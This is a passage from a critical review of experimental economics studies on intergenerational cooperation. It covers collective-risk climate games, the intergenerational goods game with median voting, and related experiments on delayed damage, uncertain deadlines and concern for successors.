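Emissions under delay began about 1.3 units lower than with immediate damage, then rose by 0.09 units a round. At that rate the difference would disappear after about fourteen rounds, and the games in this condition lasted seventeen on average. One possible reason for the rise is that retaliation takes longer to hurt. If a player starts to emit more in the first round, the others respond in the second, but the damage from their response doesn't reach him until the fourth. According to Ghidoni and colleagues, self-interested players can sustain full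 cooperation with immediate damage if the chance of another round is above roughly 30%. With delayed damage it must be above 70%, or 84% if players react only to the damage they suffer and not to the emissions they can see. The actual chance was higher than all three thresholds, so cooperation was still possible with delay, but it was more fragile.

Some players in the experiment reacted to emissions, some to damage and some to both. Ghidoni and colleagues suspect that this mixture helps explain the rising trend. In *Carbon is forever*, Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni report that cooperation similarly started high and then steadily declined in a game where pollution accumulates and keeps causing damage. The two studies share the sessions with immediate damage, so the second is not fully independent support. Both suggest that a short experiment may miss the harm that delay does to cooperation.

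### When nobody knows the deadline

The standard collective-risk game has a known last round, which lets players put off paying. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) varied how uncertain the last round was. They recruited 246 people in Brussels, in 41 groups of six, and kept the payments, target and 90% risk of the 2008 game but did not mention the climate. In one condition, the game ended after exactly ten rounds. In a second, it had a one-in-three chance of ending after round 8 and after each later round. In a third, it had a one-in-five chance of ending after round 6 and after each later round. Players in all three conditions knew that the game would last ten rounds on average.

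Players who did not know the deadline paid earlier. In both uncertain conditions, successful groups reached the target by about round 8 on average, while successful groups with a known deadline reached it only in the last round. But paying earlier did not make groups more likely to succeed. About two thirds of groups succeeded with a known deadline, a similar share succeeded in one uncertain condition, and fewer succeeded in the other.

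The rules help explain this pattern. A group that finishes in round 8 is safe in the second condition, but in the third the game has a 36% chance of ending before round 8 begins. To be safe in the third condition, a group must finish by round 6, which means contributing 20 of a possible 24 units each round and leaves almost no room for free riders.

Uncertainty also made contributions more unequal. Fewer players gave exactly the fair share, and more gave either above or below it. In the successful groups, players tended to give more after the others had given more in the previous round, which did not happen with a known deadline. Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that an uncertain future encourages people to respond early and reciprocate. This seems right but incomplete, because early contributions also gave others the chance to contribute less. And since everyone collected their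 money at the end of the session, the experiment shows how people deal with an unknown deadline but provides little evidence about rewards that are years away.

### Does feeling the damage help?

Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders overloading those who mitigate*, tested the common hope that suffering climate damage will motivate people when distant benefits do not. Their participants were 540 University of Nottingham students in 90 groups of six, with 30 groups in each of three conditions. All groups played the 2008 game at 90% risk, for pounds instead of euros.

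In two of the conditions, groups also had interim targets of £24, £48, £72 and £96 after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. These are the amounts a group collects if everyone pays the fair share from the start. Each time a group missed an interim target, all six members lost money. The loss was always £1 each in one condition, and £1, £4, £8 and £16 for the successive targets in the other. Payments towards the interim targets also counted towards the final one, so a group that meant to reach the final target could avoid every loss without paying more in total.

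Nine of the 30 groups with constant losses and twelve of the 30 with rising losses met all four interim targets. Contributions rose shortly before some of the dates when damage could occur and fell again afterwards. About the same share of groups reached the final target in all three conditions, although 30 groups per condition would be too few to reveal a modest improvement.

The interim losses could also undermine cooperation, because each one came out of the money that players were trying to protect. A group that fell behind had less left to contribute and less to lose at the end. The four groups with the heaviest combined losses all missed the final target. Groups that overshot the target did so by an average of £4.60 without interim losses, £6.77 with constant losses and £8.57 with rising losses.

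Milinski and Innocenti attribute the lack of improvement to "extortioners", their word for players who paid less than £20 in total. About a third of players were extortioners in every condition, and they paid no more when damage threatened. The other players often made up the shortfall, since paying extra was better than losing everything, but they rarely could when four or five of the six group members were extortioners.

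The term "extortioner" goes beyond what the data support. A player who paid £18 counts as an extortioner whether he was exploiting the others or had misjudged the last round. Milinski and Innocenti also point out that a player's first payment predicts his total, but a little of that correlation arises because the total includes the first payment. The Max Planck Society's *'Extortionate' free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) goes further and describes extortioners as a fixed type whom nobody can discipline. The experiment included no attempt to discipline them, because the damage hit generous and selfish members equally.

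In the model of Ghidoni and colleagues, damage can increase emissions because players who react to it take an accident as a sign that someone has emitted too much, and they retaliate by emitting more.

The Nottingham students knew the size and date of every loss in advance, so suffering one taught them nothing about the danger, whereas a real flood may convince a doubter that the climate is changing. Studies of British households that Milinski and Innocenti cite suggest that people who had lived through floods and heatwaves believed more strongly in climate change afterwards but did not change what they did.

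## What happens when each generation decides once and only its successors gain?

In the intergenerational goods game, only people who play later suffer the damage, whereas the students in Nottingham and Bologna suffered the damage they caused. Hauser and colleagues designed the game to study cooperation with people who cannot return a favour. It also avoids two complications of the tree condition, because the later players receive ordinary money and are in groups of only five.

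### The rules

1. Five players form the first generation. They share a pool of 100 units, which are worth money.
2. Each player decides independently how many units to take, from 0 to 20.
3. If the five take 50 units or less in total, the pool refills to 100 units for the next generation. The fair share is therefore 10 units each.
4. If they take more than 50 units, they keep what they took, but the pool stays empty and all later generations get nothing.
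5. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another one follows. This is the continuation probability, written as delta, and it makes a game last five generations on average.

The players were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each received 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to another dollar in the game. If the maximum of 20 units was worth that dollar, a player who took the fair share gave up 50 cents. New players learned whether the generation before them had left the pool full, but not how many generations had come before. If the pool was empty, they made no decision and received only the 50 cents for taking part.

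Hauser and colleagues excluded nearly half of the participants for failing at least one of two quizzes on the rules, so the results describe people who understood the game.

### Why a selfish player takes 20 units

A player's earnings depend on his own choice and on what earlier generations did:

earnings = the units he takes, if every earlier generation took 50 units or less;

earnings = 0, otherwise.

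This formula doesn't include the other four members of his generation or later generations, so 20 units are worth more to him than any smaller number, whatever he expects the others to do. A higher continuation probability doesn't change this, because he gains nothing from a longer future.

A selfish player can have a reason to pay in the collective-risk game, and even in the ordinary public goods game he gains when other members of his group cooperate. Hauser and colleagues point out that a player in the intergenerational goods game gains only if an earlier generation cooperated, and he cannot influence people who have already played. Purely selfish players would empty every pool in the first generation.

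Restraint produces a much higher total across generations. If each generation takes 50 units, all the players in a game together earn 50 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 250 units on average. If the first generation takes everything, the total is 100.

A player who cares about later people must ask whether his own choice matters. That depends on how much the other four take:

| Units the other four take together | If he takes 10 | If he takes 20 |
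|---|---|---|
| 30 or less | pool refills | pool refills |
| 31 to 40 | pool refills | pool stays empty |
| 41 to 50 | pool stays empty, unless he takes even less | pool stays empty |
| more than 50 | pool stays empty | pool stays empty |

Suppose a player is sure that the others in his generation will take 40 units in total. By giving up 10 units, he saves the pool for the next generation, which has an 80% chance of existing. If that generation takes everything, later players gain 80 units on average. If it and all its successors take 50, later players gain 200 on average. So he should hold back if he values a unit for a later player at more than 12.5% of a unit for himself, or more than 5% if he trusts later generations to hold back too.

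That requires little generosity, but the player can seldom be sure that the others will take between 31 and 40 units. If he sees only a one-in-five chance of this, the break-even values rise to 62.5% and 25%. Hauser and colleagues reason that a conditional cooperator would hold back only if he expected the other four players and all later generations to do the same.

### What the groups did

Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools in an unregulated condition, in which each player decided individually how much to take. In the other six conditions, some or all of the players voted on how much to take.

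In the unregulated condition, 68% of the players who had a full pool in front of them took 10 units or less. Hauser and colleagues call them cooperators and everyone else defectors. Yet the pools vanished within three generations:

| Generation | Games that reached it | Full pools it received | Groups that left a full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
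| 4 | 13 | 0 | none could |

Two of the 20 games ended by chance after the first generation. Of the 18 pools that continued, four were full when the second generation arrived. The researchers recruited 96 groups, or 480 people, for this condition, but only 26 groups had a decision to make. The other 70 groups, or 350 people, found the pool empty.

Players took about 11.5 units on average, leaving more than 40% of the 20 they could have taken, whereas selfish players would have taken all 20. Because the units left in the pool benefit only later players, these choices are fairly direct evidence of concern for them. However, the fair share of 10 units is also the midpoint between 0 and 20, so some players who seem cooperative may have picked the middle number out of habit.

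With 4 successes in only 20 pools, the true success rate of a first generation could lie anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The stakes were also low, though Hauser and colleagues cite studies in which people on Mechanical Turk were about as generous as laboratory participants who played for ten times as much. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment directly, and a laboratory version with groups of three closely matched the unregulated result.

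### How a minority empties the pool

A group of five average players would take about 57 units, only 7 more than the pool can sustain. But individual players differed widely. Cooperators took at most 10 units each, so defectors must have taken at least 14.6 on average.

If one person takes 20 units, the other four can save the pool only by taking no more than 30 in total, an average of 7.5 each. They must give up a quarter of their fair share to make up for someone they cannot see. If two players take 20 each, the other three can take an average of only 3.3. If three do, the pool is lost even if the remaining two take nothing.

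With 68% cooperators, chance alone would produce these groups of five:

| Defectors in the group | Share of groups |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| One | 34% |
| Two | 32% |
| Three or more | 19% |

Cooperators are in the majority in about 81% of the groups, but only 15% of the groups have no defector. Six of the 26 groups with a full pool (23%) actually saved it. That is slightly more than 15%, perhaps because some players made up for a defector by taking less than 10 units, but the difference could easily be chance.

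Martin Nowak, one of the researchers, said in *Tomorrow isn't such a long time*, a Harvard news article about the experiment, that typically four players were generous and one took the maximum. He is right that a minority usually caused the damage, but groups with two defectors should have been nearly as common as groups with one.

How the cooperators are distributed also matters. Hauser and colleagues give the example of five cooperators who take 10 units each and five people who take 20 each. If the cooperators happen to form one group, one of the two pools survives. Any other division into two groups destroys both pools.

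In the unregulated condition, the mostly cooperative players also earned less than wholly selfish players would have. Together they took about 1,490 units. If all of them had been selfish, the 20 first generations would have taken 100 units each, or 2,000 in total. If every group had kept to the fair share, the 96 groups would have taken 4,800. The cooperators' restraint was largely wasted because they left units in pools that their partners then destroyed. Groups that narrowly miss the target in the collective-risk game lose money for the same reason.

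### Earlier experiments with successive groups

Economists had studied successive users of a resource before 2014, mostly with games in which the resource shrinks gradually. Chermak and Krause (2002), in *Individual Response, Information, and Intergenerational Common Pool Problems*, used overlapping generations. Three players entered one period apart and each stayed for three periods, so the first and last periods had only one player. Some players knew their position in the sequence and others did not.

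Chermak and Krause mainly looked for links between how much people took and personal traits such as gender, religion and politics, according to *An intergenerational common pool resource experiment* (Fischer, Irlenbusch and Sadrieh, 2004). Many of the links depended on whether players knew their position. For example, players without a religious affiliation took significantly less when they knew it. Such a design reveals little about concern for successors, because a player who stays for three periods also has his own later income to protect.

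Fischer and colleagues removed that motive by letting each player decide only once. They recruited about 160 people around the University of Bonn and divided them into groups of three. They left the last groups out of the analysis because those players could have noticed that few newcomers were arriving and guessed that nobody would follow them. The remaining 144 people formed sequences of four generations. Members of a group sat at different places on campus and never met. Each player chose a number from 1 to 8, which represented how heavily they exploited a common resource. Players did not know their position in the sequence or what earlier groups had chosen.

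Each player's income was a percentage of the stock his group inherited. The group earned the most in total if everyone chose 3. A selfish player had a reason to choose more, because he received a larger part of the total while the other two bore part of the loss. If all three were selfish and expected the others to be selfish, each would choose 6 and earn only half as much as if everyone had chosen 3. Restraint could therefore benefit the present group too, unlike in the intergenerational goods game.

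The researchers varied what the choices did to the next group's stock:

- **Slow growth.** The stock shrinks if the three choices add up to more than 6. Selfish groups halve it in every generation.
- **Fast growth.** The stock shrinks only if the choices add up to more than 21. Even selfish groups leave more than they received.
- **No link.** Every group starts with the same stock, whatever the group before it did.

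| | Slow growth | Fast growth | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average choice (1 to 8) | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Choice that players expected of each partner | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Average stock of the fourth generation (first generation: 9.15 marks) | 1.5 marks | 21.5 marks | 9.15 marks |

Players whose successors depended on their restraint did not hold back more than players without successors. The difference between 5.4 and 5.3 is not statistically significant. In the slow-growth condition, three generations of selfish players would have left the fourth a stock of 1.14 marks, and three generations that each chose 3 would have left 6.13 marks. The actual groups left about 1.50 marks, so their restraint did almost nothing for the fourth generation.

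Players in the slow-growth condition expected each other to hold back. Fischer and colleagues paid players for accurate guesses about how much their two partners would take, and players in this condition guessed well below the true amounts. Almost two thirds of them took more than they expected their partners to take. The thought of later generations seems to have made people more optimistic about others without changing what they did themselves. The payoffs may explain part of this, because in this game a selfish player gains more from taking more when the others take less. In the intergenerational goods game, that gain doesn't depend on what others take.

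More surprisingly, players held back most in the fast-growth condition, where their successors would be richer than they were anyway. This fits badly with Schelling's view that people seldom give to those who are better off. Fischer and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Players saw tables of how their choices would change the stock, and they may have responded to the fast-growth table because it showed only increases, while the slow-growth table showed mostly decreases. Sadrieh had also run a version in which one player decided for each generation, and found that players' choices fitted a "warm glow" better than a wish to leave later players the same opportunities. Warm glow is the satisfaction of giving something, even if the gift is small or unnecessary.

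The finding that successors make no difference to restraint rests on 48 people per condition. *When money is not enough* (2026) reports two pre-registered experiments, with 1,167 and 1,093 participants, that used a different common-pool game. In those experiments, by contrast, people who knew that their decisions would affect a future generation were more likely to choose sustainably. The larger experiments deserve more weight, but both results may be right, since a resource that is hard to preserve could discourage people who would otherwise make an effort.

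Hauser and colleagues had no condition without a later generation. They could still show that people hold back, because players had no monetary reason to leave anything. But without that comparison, they could not measure how much more people take when the harm falls on successors instead of themselves.

### When the next group plays a week later

An experiment at the University of Bern provides that comparison. In *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, Baumgartner, Guizar Rosales and Knoch (2023) adapted the intergenerational goods game for groups of four. Four students who took part on the same day formed the present group, and four others who came about seven days later formed the next one.

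Each student made 16 separate decisions, taking between 0 and 20 points each time, with each point worth one Swiss franc. The group limit was 40 points, or 10 per player. The researchers later paid out two of the decisions, chosen at random. In eight decisions, a group that exceeded the limit lost 80% of its own earnings from that decision. In the other eight, a group that exceeded the limit kept everything and the next group lost 80%.

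The first kind of decision resembles the collective-risk game. If the other three players take a total of 30 points, a player who takes 10 keeps all 10, while a player who takes 20 pushes the group over the limit and keeps only 4. In the second kind, a player who takes 20 keeps all 20 whatever happens. That player gains 10 points by exceeding their share, but the next group loses a total of 32 points if it stays within its own limit.

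Of the 72 students, 36 typically took 10 points or less when the next group was at risk, and 36 took more. The two halves took similar amounts when their own group was at risk. The difference between them appeared only when the harm fell on strangers:

| | Students who typically kept to 10 points | Students who typically took more |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 36 | 36 |
| Extra points taken when the next group bore the loss | 0.5 | 6.7 |

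On average, then, students took about 3.6 points more when the next group would bear the loss. This difference is a better measure of the effect of changing the victims than the fall from cash to oak trees, because the amounts and group sizes stayed the same and the loss was always in francs. But the students made both kinds of decision one after another, with a label on the screen naming the affected group. The labels may have drawn attention to a difference they would otherwise hardly have noticed.

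Half of the students barely distinguished between their own group and the next, which the average does not show. Students who placed more importance on altruistic values took less from their successors. The researchers scanned the students' brains during the game and found that sustainable choices were correlated with stronger connections within and between regions that other studies associate with self-control and with taking another person's perspective. These correlations do not show that either ability causes restraint.

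If groups of four formed at random from this population, only one in sixteen would consist entirely of students who kept to the limit. The other groups would depend on some members taking less than their share. The proportion of cooperators was also lower than on Mechanical Turk (50% against 68%), but the week's wait may not be the reason, because the students played for more money, decided eight times instead of once, and could harm only one later group instead of all of them. Baumgartner and colleagues did not run a version in which the next group played immediately, so the effect of the seven-day wait is unknown.

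### What the design leaves out

The intergenerational goods game contains no real delay. Hauser and colleagues treat the continuation probability as a stand-in for discounting, since a generation that may never exist counts for less. But an uncertain benefit differs from a late one, and they say their approach may miss important parts of the psychology of discounting.

The generations in these experiments also do not overlap. Real parents and children live alongside each other for decades, and a generation that exploits its successors may later need their taxes, labour or care. In theory, this can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish people. Offerman, Potters and Verbon tested the idea in a simple game (*Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, 1998) and found that players did not take advantage of the overlap without help. Overlap may therefore matter less than the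 theory suggests, at least in a laboratory.

Successors in Hauser and colleagues' game cannot respond to what earlier generations decide. That is realistic for people who will be born in two hundred years, but less so for today's teenagers, who will soon vote. Farjam (2019), in *Data for: If future generations had a say*, describes an online experiment that gave later generations a veto over how the resource was shared. In that experiment, early generations took the same amount however many generations came after them. Players who added up the benefits to everyone would have taken less when more people stood to lose, so the participants evidently did not reason this way.

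Later generations in the game can never be richer than the first. At best they find the same 100 units, and at worst nothing. Schelling expected real descendants to be better off than the people who pay for climate protection, which weakens the case for sacrifice. If later players were twice as rich and *η* in the discounting formula equalled 1, an additional unit would be worth half as much to them, and the generosity needed to hold back would double, from between 5% and 12.5% to between 10% and 25%. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this omission and add that later people may have technology that makes today's environmental problems easier to solve.

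The game also leaves out family ties, so its players are probably less generous than people would be in real life. Future generations include our own children and grandchildren, and Hauser and colleagues expect these ties to strengthen cooperation.

Most resources also lack the game's sharp limit. A group that takes 51 units does as much harm as one that takes 100, and no later group can repair it. A fishery or a forest usually declines gradually, as in the Bonn experiment, and a careful generation can often restore part of what a careless one destroyed. The limit makes the game a reasonable model of a tipping point whose position everyone knows, but it also lets one or two greedy players destroy the resource, which they could seldom do to a forest.

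## Do groups fail because they do not care about successors, or because they doubt what others will do?

A player who takes 20 units from a full pool or pays nothing into the climate account may care too little about people who come later, or may doubt that the rest of his group will cooperate. He may also trust his group but expect the next generation to waste whatever he leaves. Researchers have to change the game to tell these explanations apart.

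| Change to the game | Prediction if players care too little | Prediction if players doubt each other |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides for each generation | He takes too much, as before | He shows far more restraint |
| Players earn money when their successors do well | Successive players restrain themselves as much as permanent ones | They still restrain themselves less |
| Players say what they expect of the others | They take a lot whatever they expect | They take a lot when they expect others to |

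### One person per generation

Bayle and colleagues recruited visitors to public science events in Montpellier for a game of five generations, with a pool of 60 units that refilled if a generation took no more than 30. In one version, a single person decided for each generation, with no other members to worry about, and could take up to 60 units. In the other, three people decided at the same time without talking, and each could take up to 20. The researchers set the value of a unit so that taking half the maximum instead of all of it cost a player €4.50 in both versions.

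In the first generation, 97.8% of the 137 single players kept to the limit, but only 69.9% of the 123 players in groups of three kept to their fair share. From the cooperation rates, Bayle and colleagues estimate that the pool would last 4.7 of the five generations with single players and 1.7 with groups of three. In their simulations using the amounts people actually took, the pool lasts longer with groups than this estimate, because a sizeable minority took only about 5 units and made up for greedier partners.

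Most of these people were evidently willing to take less for the sake of their successors when nobody else could deplete the pool. But a single player is also solely responsible if the pool runs out, while a group member can justify taking more by assuming that the others will hold back. Bayle and colleagues mention this possibility and acknowledge that they did not ask players what they expected of each other. They also suspect that visitors to a science festival care more about the environment than most people.

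Single players are not always so generous. Bosetti, Dennig and colleagues (2022), in *Forward-looking belief elicitation enhances intergenerational beneficence*, ran chains of single players on Mechanical Turk. Each could keep all their money or give up 10 cents to give the next player 20 cents more. Only 46% gave up the money. Generosity did more good in Montpellier, where a first player who gave up 30 units saved at least 60 for later players, and 150 if those players also showed restraint. Concern for successors is common, but how many people act on it depends on how much the sacrifice helps.

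### Paying players for their successors' results

Bayle and colleagues removed players' doubt about what their contemporaries would do. In *Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments*, Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues (2015) had already removed the lack of concern for successors instead, by paying players for what their successors earned.

In their game, three players each choose an emission level *x* in every period, from 4 to 24 units. A player's benefit in experimental dollars is

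208*x* − 6.5*x*².

The emissions add to a stock of pollution, 30% of which remains from one period to the next:

next stock = 0.3 × present stock + emissions of all three players.

Every unit in the stock costs each player about 26.9 dollars per period. New emissions do no damage until the next period, which follows with a probability of 75%. An additional unit of emissions brings a player 208 − 13*x* dollars at once, and the best choice depends on whose damage he counts:

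- **Short-sighted: 16 units.** He ignores the future and emits until another unit brings him nothing.
- **Looking ahead for himself: 14 units.** An additional unit costs him 26.9 dollars in the next period, 30% of that in the one after, and so on. Allowing for the chance that the game ends, this adds up to 0.75 × 26.9 ÷ (1 − 0.75 × 0.3), or 26 dollars. He stops when another unit brings him less than 26 dollars.
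- **Fully cooperative: 10 units.** He counts the damage to all three players, which is 78 dollars.

If all three players emit *x* units in every period, each can expect to earn 2,812 − 26 × (*x* − 10)² dollars over the whole game. That is 2,812 dollars at 10 units, 2,396 at 14 and 1,876 at 16.

Cutting emissions from 14 to 10 depends on trust. A player who cuts for one period loses a net 104 dollars and gives each of the other two 104. If all three cut, each gains 104. A self-interested player therefore has a reason to emit 10 only if doing so affects what the others do later. If everyone is emitting 10 and he switches to 14, he gains 104 dollars, but if this leads everyone to emit 14 from then on, he loses an average of 312 dollars over the later periods. So he should stay at 10 only if switching would raise the chance of such a collapse by more than about 33 percentage points.

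Sherstyuk and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **Long-lived.** The same three people play every period and earn the total.
- **Own pay.** Three new people play each period and earn only what they make in it.
- **Linked pay.** Three new people play each period. Each earns what he makes in it, plus everything that later players in his position make.

For example, if one position earns 911, 296, 400 and 481 dollars in four periods, a long-lived player earns all 2,088. With own pay, four successive players each earn one of these sums. With linked pay, the first player earns 2,088, the second 1,177, the third 881 and the fourth 481. Linked pay gives successive players the same financial stake in the future as long-lived players.

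The 162 participants formed 15 chains, which lasted from three to nine periods. Participants practised for at least six periods and had a calculator that showed how their choices would affect later earnings. The researchers deliberately made cooperation easy by using identical players, pollution that decays quickly and a starting stock that full cooperation would maintain.

### What the groups chose

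Participants ordered tokens that stood for emissions. The table converts them into units of emissions.

| | Long-lived | Linked pay | Own pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Average emissions per player | 11.0 | 12.2 | 14.0 |
| Estimated level towards which emissions moved | 10.0 | 12.6 | 13.7 |
| Emissions that players expected of each other | about 11 | about 11.5 | about 13.5 |
| Average emissions that players advised | 10.4 | 11.1 | 13.1 |
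| Average stock of pollution (42.9 if everyone emits 10) | 46.8 | 49.8 | 55.1 |
| Share of the possible gain from cooperation | 95% | 76% | 50% |

The last row, calculated from the payoffs, shows how much of the difference between 1,876 and 2,812 dollars the chains gained in each condition. The calculation assumes that every chain made its average choice in every period, so it slightly overstates the results.

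Long-lived players learned to cooperate almost fully. Players with own pay emitted 14 units on average, although 16 would have earned them the most, so they went a third of the way towards full cooperation for the sake of strangers. Restraint also cost them more, because the researchers used a higher exchange rate in this condition to make up for the shorter earning period. Emitting 10 units instead of 16 in the first period cost a player with own pay about $4.70, compared with about $1.20 in the other conditions.

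Linked pay did not reliably produce the cooperation seen in long-lived groups. Two of its five chains cooperated about as well, averaging 9.1 and 10.7 units. The other three averaged 13.7 or 13.8, close to what people choose if they plan ahead but consider only their own payoffs. Low concern for successors cannot easily explain this difference, because all five chains had the same incentives. Both 10 and 14 units are equilibria of this game for players with a stake in every period, so a chain can settle at either level.

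The statistical evidence for the gap between linked pay and long-lived players is mixed. A comparison of the chains' averages shows no significant difference (p = 0.43). A regression that estimates where emissions were heading shows a clear one (p = 0.005), but it relies on only 15 independent chains, and such regressions tend to overstate their precision with so few. Linked pay may also differ from long-lived play in other ways. The instructions told players with linked pay that they would receive their main payment only after their chain had ended, so they had to wait and come back for it. Long-lived players had more periods in which to learn the game and each other's habits. Sherstyuk and colleagues mention that the conditions could also have changed how people respond to the risk that the game ends.

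### Doubt or free-riding?

The researchers paid players for accurate guesses about the other two players' choices. Long-lived players emitted about 0.1 units less than they expected the others to emit, while players with linked pay emitted about 0.8 units more (p = 0.012 for the difference). In 53% of positions with linked pay, players mostly emitted more than they expected their partners to, compared with 28% of positions in long-lived groups.

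Sherstyuk and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of strategic uncertainty, but this is only partly convincing. Players who doubted their partners would have expected high emissions from them, yet players with linked pay expected almost as much restraint as long-lived players did. They showed less restraint themselves than they expected from others. Fischer and colleagues found the same pattern in Bonn and called it optimistic free-riding.

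Doubt about successors is a better explanation. A player with linked pay who expects later players to emit 14 units whatever he does has no financial reason to emit 10, even if he is sure that his present partners will emit 10. A long-lived player can at least rely on himself to follow his own plan in the next period, and his partners can see whether he does. Sherstyuk and colleagues inferred this doubt, since they never asked players to predict their successors' choices.

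The best evidence for doubt about others comes from the advice that players left for the next period. Among those who justified their advice by their own long-term interest, most long-lived players recommended 10 units or less, while most players with linked pay recommended 12 to 14. So people with the same stated aim and the same incentives recommended a less ambitious plan when strangers had to carry it out.

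### What players passed on

After each period, every player could suggest a number and write a comment. Later players in the chain saw all the earlier choices and suggestions. Players in the long-lived groups used this to talk to each other. In one group, they began by telling each other to go lower, and by the end a player was urging everyone to stay at 10 units. In the long-lived groups, 72% of suggestions were for 10 units or less, compared with 40% with linked pay and 21% with own pay.

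With own pay, 39% of suggestions were for 16 units or more. In one such chain, a player in the fourth period asked successors to stay at 12 units or below "to save your future generations". In the fifth, another player wrote, "Get the most out of it NOW!" With linked pay, players tended to recommend more restraint than they showed. One in effect advised free-riding, by suggesting a middling number on the assumption that others would pick a low one.

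Sherstyuk and colleagues conclude that advice can help successive groups but can also pass on short-sighted play. They also attribute the restraint of players who had no financial reason for it to information, history and advice. The experiment cannot confirm this, because players in all conditions had the same information and could leave advice, and some may have cared about their successors anyway. The comments do show that communication between generations passes on whatever the earlier players believe.

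Bosetti and colleagues expect a history in which earlier players gave nothing to discourage giving, because people tend to treat their successors as their predecessors treated them. In their experiment, asking players to guess how many of the next four participants would give raised the share who gave from 46% to over 60%. The effect was largest among players who had received nothing from the person before them. Bosetti and colleagues think the question turned players' attention from the past to the future, so it may have increased giving without making players more confident in their successors.

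### Sparing successors a loss

People's concern for successors also depends on how a sacrifice would affect those successors and who else could make it. *Other-regarding behavior under collective action* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on this with 168 students in Hawaii. Two "predecessors" played a simple game, and two "followers" then played a similar one with payoffs that the predecessors' choices had raised or lowered.

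In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players earn 12 dollars if both choose A and 10 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A earns 8 and the other 14. In some sessions, each predecessor who chose B lowered all the followers' payoffs by 4 dollars. In others, each who chose A raised them by 4. Choosing A might only be a favour to one's partner, so the researchers also ran sessions in which B was the helpful choice. They then compared how often the students chose A with how often they had chosen it in the same game without followers:

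| What a helpful choice did | Change when A helped the followers | Change when B helped the followers |
|---|---|---|
| Spared them a loss | up 15 points | down 13 points |
| Added to their earnings | no change | down 8 points |

The difference between the two columns is significant for losses (p = 0.03) but not for gains (p = 0.52). All six games together show the same pattern. The students were willing to keep their followers from falling behind them but hardly willing to make them richer than themselves. This agrees with Schelling's view that people seldom give to the better off, unlike the result from Bonn.

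In another game, choosing A cost a predecessor 2 dollars whatever the partner did, and only the followers could benefit. When A spared the followers a loss, 29% chose it, compared with 22% when there were no followers. When A harmed the followers, 8% chose it, compared with 25% when there were none. Some players evidently chose A for no good reason, so the comparison between the two sessions (p = 0.06) is better evidence of concern for followers than the 29% alone.

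Concern for the followers disappeared when one helper was enough to protect them, probably because each predecessor hoped that the other would help. This supports the suspicion that some of the Montpellier groups failed because their members could leave the sacrifice to each other. The concern also disappeared in a game where one helper was enough and helping cost one predecessor more than the other.

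Sherstyuk and colleagues report a further game in which it disappeared, and attribute this to uncertainty about the cost of helping. But helping in that game costs 4 dollars whatever the partner does, twice as much as in the game with the 2-dollar sacrifice. The higher cost may have deterred people, so this game provides little evidence about the effect of uncertainty.

Caring about followers can make it harder for the present group to cooperate. In a coordination game, two predecessors each earned 12 dollars if both chose A and 10 if both chose B, but a player who chose A while the other chose B earned 6. Without followers, 75% chose A, compared with 46% when choosing B spared the followers a loss.

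The followers' behaviour also suggests that doubting one's successors is reasonable. Followers tended to copy the predecessor from their own group, whom they had met in a short introduction, and to do the opposite of the predecessor from the other group, whether or not this benefited them. They were no more likely to cooperate when both predecessors had cooperated, and if anything slightly less likely.

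### Why one remedy is not enough

Bayle and colleagues combine concern and confidence in a single condition. Let *β* be the weight that a player gives to later generations and *p* his confidence that the others will hold back enough for his own restraint to save the pool. In their game for three, he takes his fair share of 10 units instead of 20 if

*β* × *p* ≥ 0.25.

If he must go down to 5 units to make up for a greedy partner, the product must be at least 0.33.

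Because *β* is multiplied by the player's confidence that the others will hold back, a high value of one cannot make up for a very low value of the other. A player with a *β* of 1 still takes 20 units if he thinks there is only a 20% chance that the others will hold back, and so does a player with a *β* of 0.2 who is certain that they will. For someone with a *β* of 0.5 and 30% confidence, the product is 0.15. An appeal that raised his *β* to 0.8 would bring the product to 0.24, still slightly too low for him to hold back. Doubling his confidence would bring it to 0.30, and he would hold back.

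The formula covers only doubt about contemporaries, but the experiment with linked pay suggests that doubt about successors has a similar effect. Paying players for later results gave them a reason to care, but three of the five chains still emitted far more than the cooperative level. Conversely, a binding vote can reassure people that their own group will not overuse a resource, but as Bosetti and colleagues point out, it protects later generations only if most voters want to protect them.

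## Can a binding vote protect later generations?

Most players who found a full pool in the intergenerational goods game limited what they took, but the pools still ran out within three generations. Hauser and colleagues therefore tested versions in which players vote instead of each taking what they like. Each of the five players proposes an amount from 0 to 20 units, and everyone receives the median proposal. Because all five take the same amount, the pool refills whenever the median is 10 or less.

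Suppose the five players want 8, 9, 10, 12 and 17 units. If each takes that amount, the total is 56 and the pool stays empty. If they propose the same numbers in a vote, the median is 10, so the group takes 50 units and the next generation gets a full pool. Proposing 17 has the same effect on the result as proposing 11.

An unusually generous vote has as little effect on the median as an unusually greedy one. If three people want 12 units and two want 5, individual choices use 46 units in total and the pool survives, but a vote gives everyone 12, for a total of 60, and the pool is exhausted. Greed caused most of the depletion in the unregulated condition, though, so the rule should help more often than it hurts.

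### Why selfish voters would take everything

Economists already knew that median voting solves the ordinary public goods game, even if every player is selfish. In the four-player version from the first section, a player who must give the same amount *c* as everyone else earns

20 − *c* + ½ × 4*c* = 20 + *c*.

Under a binding vote, a selfish player does best if everyone gives all 20 tokens, so he votes for that. The vote works because nobody can hold back while the others give. It should also work in the collective-risk game at 90% risk, where even a selfish player is better off if everyone pays the fair share.

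When the pool is full in the intergenerational goods game, median voting gives each player the median proposal. A selfish player wants the highest possible median and so proposes 20. Five selfish voters would therefore empty the pool in the first generation, as they would without a vote. Hauser and colleagues conclude that an economist who assumes self-interest would not recommend median voting. The vote can help only if enough people care about their successors.

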